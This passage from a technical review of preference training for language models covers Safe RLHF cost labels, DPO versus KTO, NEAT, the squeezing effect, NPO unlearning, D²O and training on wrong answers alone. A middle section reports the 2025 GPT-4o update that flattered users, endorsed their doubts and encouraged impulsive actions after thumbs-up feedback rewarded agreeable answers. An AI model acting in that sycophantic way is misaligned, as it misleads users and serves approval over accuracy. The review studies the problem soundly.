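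Dai and colleagues' ablations are more informative about the labels. When they used the score of a safe-or-harmful classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the combined cost model, which fits the earlier point that a good-or-bad label loses differences of degree. Without the labels, the cost had no zero point for adjusting the multiplier, so the learner had to subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed rate. They tried seven rates, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the full method.

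The labels were also easier to learn than the comparisons. Across all three rounds of data, the final cost model correctly predicted 86 per cent of safety labels and 70 per cent of comparisons. Annotators agreed on harm comparisons about 67 per cent of the time.

Later researchers kept zero cost as the boundary between harmless and harmful answers but disagreed about how to learn it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also counts answers with a positive cost as harmful, but replaces the limit on average cost with a probabilistic constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises training a cost model on both comparisons and labels, and gives two safe answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. Its own cost model, trained only on labels, classified both correctly, but two chosen examples don't show how common such errors are.

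### Paired and unpaired training compared since 2025

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing little except the loss. The training pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Parameters | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
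| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The two methods scored similarly up to 3 billion parameters, but DPO was 3.6 points ahead at 7 billion. The low scores at 3 billion are mostly due to answers in the wrong format. A bug in the random seeding made repeated runs identical, and Li didn't rerun the largest models after fixing it, so it is unknown how much the scores in the last row vary by chance.

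Li also used one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for both methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, and recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Identical settings may therefore have put KTO at a disadvantage, though it still matched DPO on the smaller models.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, avoided this problem by tuning each method separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. They compared four pairwise losses, including DPO, with four *pointwise* losses, which score each answer without reference to its partner. They used Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After tuning, no method did better than DPO overall, and whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise affected quality more than any other design difference.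 The gaps appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. KTO, which is also pointwise, wasn't tested.

They attribute the pairwise advantage to differences between prompts. Both answers to a hard prompt may be poor, and both answers to an easy one may be good. A pairwise loss needs only the difference between the two answers, while a pointwise loss has to treat the better of two poor answers as good and the worse of two good answers as bad.

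Researchers often turn comparisons into single labels that nobody gave, which is the reverse of the problem with artificial pairs in the control experiments. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, splits 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs in this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own splitting a naive assumption, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' results suggest that it can do real harm.

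Programming allows a fairer test, because running the code shows whether each answer works, so both paired and single labels can be accurate. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models with DPO and KTO on the same pool of programs. DPO gets pairs of one passing and one failing program, while KTO gets the programs individually. Across seven scores, KTO was ahead on five and DPO on two, and the largest gap was 1.2 percentage points.

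Paired data can therefore give better results than single labels, most clearly when the pairs are genuine and the single labels come from splitting them. When both kinds of label are accurate, the choice may matter little. These comparisons are limited evidence about real users. Li used small open models released in 2024 or earlier, as did Gorbatovski and colleagues. The researchers also always began with several answers to each prompt, whereas a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks would seldom contain two marked answers to the same prompt, so a developer could not use DPO on most of it.

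Where the answers come from may matter more than how people label them. In Li's tests at 1.5 billion parameters, a method that kept generating and scoring new answers solved 58.0 per cent of the problems, about 7 points more than KTO and 9 more than DPO. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also observes that training on fresh answers generally works better, but reports that modified versions of methods such as DPO and KTO can match it using stored answers.

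### Bad answers made to order

Preference datasets may contain few clearly bad answers. In *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an existing reward model to score both answers in each pair of a widely used dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. The scores differed by more than 1 point in only about a quarter of the pairs, and by more than 5 points in fewer than 0.5 per cent.

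Their method, NEAT, makes the model produce bad answers during training. For each question, one added instruction asks for a helpful and harmless answer, and another tells the model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot". The reward model scores both new answers along with the existing ones. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{best}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{rank}}-\beta\,L_{\text{worst}}.$$

L_best trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer. L_rank penalises the model whenever it makes a lower-scoring answer more probable than a higher-scoring one, after adjusting for length. L_worst is the ordinary imitation loss on the lowest-scoring answer, and subtracting it makes that answer less likely.

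The last term can fall without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. KTO avoids this with a loss that levels off. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) weight good and bad answers separately and also push down the log-probability of bad ones. They add a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which they found was necessary for learning from bad answers. NEAT's loss has no such penalty, so it relies on the good answers to keep the model's language sensible.

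Qiao and colleagues tested NEAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and report better alignment than with DPO and two other methods. They say that human raters filter the generated answers, but in the algorithm the reward model does all the scoring. "Worst" therefore means the lowest score in a group, which could be an acceptable answer if the model refuses to act as a harmful chatbot. When the model does comply, its answers may be a biased sample of bad answers, since a model told to behave badly may make different mistakes from one meant to be helpful.

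### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is one example of what can happen when the labels come from users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the flattery worse.

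OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal. The case also isn't evidence against KTO in particular, because OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals and doesn't mention KTO.

The case shows that a mark's meaning depends on who gives it. Dai and colleagues' annotators checked answers against 14 kinds of harm, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read. If an answer praises a user's bad plan, the user may mark it as good because they liked the praise, and may not discover the mistake until much later, if at all. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing did.

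Pairwise comparisons might not have prevented the problem. Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small group of users and got favourable results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It had used user approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was likely to share the errors of the training signal.

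OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A rating given later could catch advice that turned out badly, but it would still come from the user, who may never learn that an answer was false. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat it as a reason to block a launch, even when users like the model.

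## Language models trained on bad answers alone

If users report bad answers but seldom mark good ones, a developer may have to train on the bad ones alone. The simplest approach is to lower the log-probability of each bad answer, whereas ordinary imitation raises the log-probability of its examples. Researchers call this *gradient ascent* because it increases the loss that imitation minimizes.

Bad examples alone don't determine what good behaviour is, so a method that works must get that information from somewhere else. Cheng cites four methods, including KTO, as empirical support for learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. But KTO also trains on good answers, and the other three, described below, get information about good answers from less obvious sources.

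### Where the probability goes

A language model gives each option i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j)} .$$

A gradient step of size η that lowers log pₖ changes the scores as follows:

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k-\eta\,(1-p_k),\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,p_i\quad(i\ne k).$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a minor burn, and the model has three possible answers. Answer C is bad advice, so the developer takes one training step of size 1 against it. A step like this raises the score of every other answer, but it raises the likeliest ones most.

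| Answer | Before | Change in score | After the step | If C were simply removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ask a doctor" | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| B: "Cool it under running water" | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| C: "Put butter on it" | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0 |

B's probability halved, although nobody criticised B. Its score rose, but A's rose ten times as much, and the probabilities have to sum to 1. About 85 per cent of the probability A gained came from B. The fall in C's score didn't cause B's drop, because lowering that score alone would have left B at 0.091.

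Further steps make things worse, with the second cutting B to 0.018 and the third to 0.007. Training keeps pushing C down at almost full strength even after C has nearly disappeared, because the push is proportional to 1 − p, which stays close to 1.

If the developer instead takes the same step against A, the most likely answer, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.882, 0.107 and 0.011. Probability spreads from A to both B and C, whereas penalising a rare answer concentrates it on the most likely one.

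### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term *squeezing effect* for the concentration of probability on the most likely answer. They prove that, for a single softmax, a training step that penalises one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. The effect is stronger when the penalised option is less likely and when the model is already confident in one answer.

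Real answers consist of many tokens whose probabilities all depend on the same network, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Ren and Sutherland tested the idea by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. Although DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers tended to fall during training, as did those of the rephrasings the researchers tracked.

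They found that the missing probability had moved to the model's most likely continuation. To measure this, they took the most likely token at each position, given the preferred answer up to that point. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest that this explains why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

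Since rare bad answers cause the most squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first made them more common by training a model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, then applied DPO. Before DPO, the model's answers won 47 per cent of comparisons with those of a normally prepared model. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69 per cent of the time and Claude 60 per cent. This worked on datasets where most rejected answers were reasonable. A developer would be more reluctant to teach a model dangerous answers in the hope of removing them later.

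Other researchers also attribute the problem to the push against rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that contribute little to the loss but still produce large, noisy gradients. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that a softer push on rejected answers markedly reduces squeezing. It is less certain how much squeezing matters in practice. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on Ren and Sutherland's paper, acknowledges that squeezing may not directly harm a model's final performance, and its experiments only cover models with up to 3 billion parameters.

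### Damping the push

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, wanted language models to forget particular training data, such as private information. They started from the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer, which leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_N\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

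Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} .$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the bad answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and an answer of 20 tokens, the weight is 0.40 when each token is half as likely as under the reference model, and 0.12 when each is a quarter as likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stops shrinking and the method becomes gradient ascent.

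Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters drift without limit under both gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). Their distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but far more slowly under NPO, in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

The damping changes the size of each step but not its direction. In the burn example, W is 1 at the start, so the first step still halves the probability of B. The second step is 91 per cent of full size with β = 0.1 and 28 per cent with β = 1. The weight depends only on how far the bad answer's probability has fallen, so it gives little early protection when that answer was rare from the start. This matters less for forgetting, because a model that has memorised a text usually gives it a high probability.

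The researchers tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 and tried to make it behave as if it had never seen 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Models trained with gradient ascent collapsed and tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. In the easiest task, their forgetting score peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply.

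In the 10 per cent task, only NPO with a *retain loss* made the model forget the authors while keeping most of its other abilities. The retain loss trains the model to imitate the correct answers about the remaining 180 authors, so here the information about good behaviour comes from labelled good examples. These examples also helped with forgetting, which improved as the researchers raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. To forget 90 per cent of the authors, they gave the retain loss 12 times the weight of the NPO loss.

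The test of forgetting is fairly lenient. A model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish its answers from those of a model never trained on data about the authors, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same. Forgetting also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The best models answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but false statements, as a model without that training might. A medical chatbot would be no safer if it replaced one dangerous dose with another it had made up.

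### Comparing bad answers with the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, use answers that the model generates itself in place of human-approved ones. They argue that human-approved answers in safety datasets are often harmful too, so training on them reinforces some of the harm. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), compares each bad answer y⁻ with the average of K generated answers y₁ to y_K. With the settings they used, the loss is

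$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar r-\alpha\,r_\theta(x,y^-)\big),$$

where r_θ is the implied reward from the previous section, r̄ is its average over the generated answers, K = 11 and α = β = 0.1. The generated answers keep the model close to sensible language, and averaging them dilutes the influence of any single harmful one.

As with the artificial pairs in the control experiments, the loss treats the generated answers as better although nobody has judged them. To make this assumption more plausible, Duan and colleagues added moral instructions to the prompts when generating the answers.

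The training started from Alpaca-7B and used about 14,000 prompts. The harmfulness and helpfulness scores in the table come from reward models. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than Alpaca's, not counting ties.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Better than Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
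| Bad answers with a damped loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| Imitation of instructed answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 41% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| D²O without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

The damped loss in the third row is NPO's loss apart from a constant factor. It reduced harm far more than gradient ascent did, but left the model less helpful than D²O did.

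D²O's success depends heavily on the instructions. Without them, it lost 95 per cent of its improvement in harmfulness and did worse than the damped loss, which uses no generated answers. This is probably because Alpaca's uninstructed answers were often harmful and D²O made them more likely. Imitating the instructed answers, with no human labels on any answer, achieved half of D²O's improvement. People wrote the instructions, which described what a good answer looks like, so they are also a form of human supervision, though Duan and colleagues count only the bad answers. They do acknowledge the dependence on instructions as a limitation.

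The labelled bad answers still contributed a lot, as the gap between imitation and D²O shows. The averaging seems to have helped too, since DPO trained on the same bad and generated answers reached a harmfulness of −2.97, compared with −4.27 for D²O.

In a further test on the small model Phi-3-mini, the researchers added good answers that GPT-4o had checked. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. This fits Cheng's proposal to use prohibitions for safety and keep preference learning for helpfulness.

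### Staying near a reference model

The method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, which the previous section mentioned for its penalty on drifting, can also train on bad answers alone. It then maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_N[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The researchers derive this by working out what the reference model would look like without its bad answers. They use the subtraction D = (U − κN)/(1 − κ) from the theory of mixtures, where the unlabelled set U is the reference model's answers and κ is the share of them that are bad. This gives β = 1/κ.

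In the burn example κ is 0.01, so β should be 100. The best probabilities are then 0.909, 0.091 and 0, as in the last column of the first table. The penalty prevents squeezing because it covers every answer the reference model might give, including B, whereas NPO's loss covers only the bad ones. A β below 100 would subtract more probability from C than it has, so the objective would have no maximum and training could lower the log-probability of C forever.

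Because β depends on κ, the unknown share of undesirable answers is again a problem. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one β for all prompts and recommend tuning it. In most of their experiments, the model generates four actions or answers at a time, and the two with the lowest scores count as bad. This gives κ = 1/2 and β = 2, the value they used for training on bad examples alone. If β is 1 or less, the objective has no maximum for any realistic data, because the formula would require every answer to be bad. In simulated control tasks, learning from bad actions alone needed a β above 1 and could collapse quickly without the penalty. Learning from good actions alone worked with or without the penalty.

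Bad examples greatly improved results in a robot-stacking experiment. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, and labelled steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitating all the recordings reached a reward of 24, and imitating only the steps labelled good reached 27. Imitating everything while pushing away from the bad steps reached 77, and combining all three signals reached 93. The researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The labels also came from a value function trained on the rewards of all 140,000 attempts, so they drew on far more information than a user's complaint does.

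Gemma 2B, a small language model, was also trained on answers that a reward model had labelled good or bad. Training on bad answers alone increased the model's reward when β was large enough, but training on both good and bad answers increased it faster.

In all these cases, the reference model supplies the missing information, in the same way as the default policy discussed earlier.

### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

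Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model's right answers and penalises its wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They had models attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times per round of training, and trained one copy only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. They call the second approach *negative-sample reinforcement*.

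They compared both with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from right and wrong answers together. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of competition problems and on the test problems of MATH, the dataset used for training. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt, and the second is the percentage it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

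| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Wrong answers, plus right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

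Trained only on wrong answers, the model came within about a point of the standard algorithms when given one attempt at each MATH problem. It also kept its ability to find a solution over many attempts, which training on right answers reduced. On AIME with 256 attempts, the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

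Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode for long reasoning switched off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0 per cent, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the model in thinking mode. Training on right answers did not improve the score. The model already had the ability, and penalising wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

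### What the checker and the starting model supply

Penalising wrong answers gives the model more information about right ones than the name suggests. Every answer to a problem is either right or wrong, so

$$P(\text{wrong})=1-P(\text{right}),$$

and lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising that of right ones. With unlimited samples, the two halves of Zhu and colleagues' experiment would have identical gradients. The differences in the table must come from practical details, such as the small number of attempts per problem and the several updates on each batch.

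Rewards tend to favour whichever right answer the model happens to produce first. Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong, and the model produces them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If it produces A and gets a reward, one training step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, so B becomes less likely although it is right. If it produces C and gets a penalty, they become 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21, so both right answers become more likely. Rewards also continue after the model has mastered a problem, whereas penalties stop. This fits the finding that training on right answers made the model's output much less varied.

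If a checker examines every attempt, the attempts it doesn't penalise have passed its check. A log of user complaints gives no such information about the answers nobody reported, so training on it alone would raise the probability of unreported falsehoods along with that of good answers.

The starting model matters because penalizing wrong answers only shifts probability to answers the model was already fairly likely to give. On average, a step raises a right answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability multiplied by the model's probability of answering wrongly. If a right answer has a probability of 0.2 and all the others are wrong, its score rises by 0.16 times the step size. If its probability is 0.001, the rise is about 0.001 times the step size. Qwen2.5-Math could already solve 97 per cent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so there were plenty of right answers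 for training to make more likely. In a subject where the model rarely gave right answers, penalizing one wrong answer would mostly make other wrong answers more likely.

This training was more stable than gradient ascent on stored answers, partly because the model generates the wrong answers itself. They are usually answers to which it assigns high probability, and penalising such answers spreads probability out. Zhu and colleagues found that training worked better without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, so they left it out, but they limited the size of updates and added a small bonus for varied output.

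### How long it keeps working

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Adding right answers at one-tenth weight avoided the decline, so longer training may need a few good examples. The researchers also caution that they tested mainly Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and only tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong.

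Squeezing may explain the decline. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis of squeezing from single tokens to whole answers in reinforcement learning, and argues that penalising improbable answers concentrates probability on the most probable one. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to be rarer, so penalties that once spread probability out could begin to concentrate it. If A and B in the burn example were both correct solutions to a mathematics problem and C a rare mistake, penalising C would halve the probability of B. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the output stayed varied in the runs they tracked, so squeezing may not be the cause. Measuring variety in the longer runs, where performance fell, would help to settle this.
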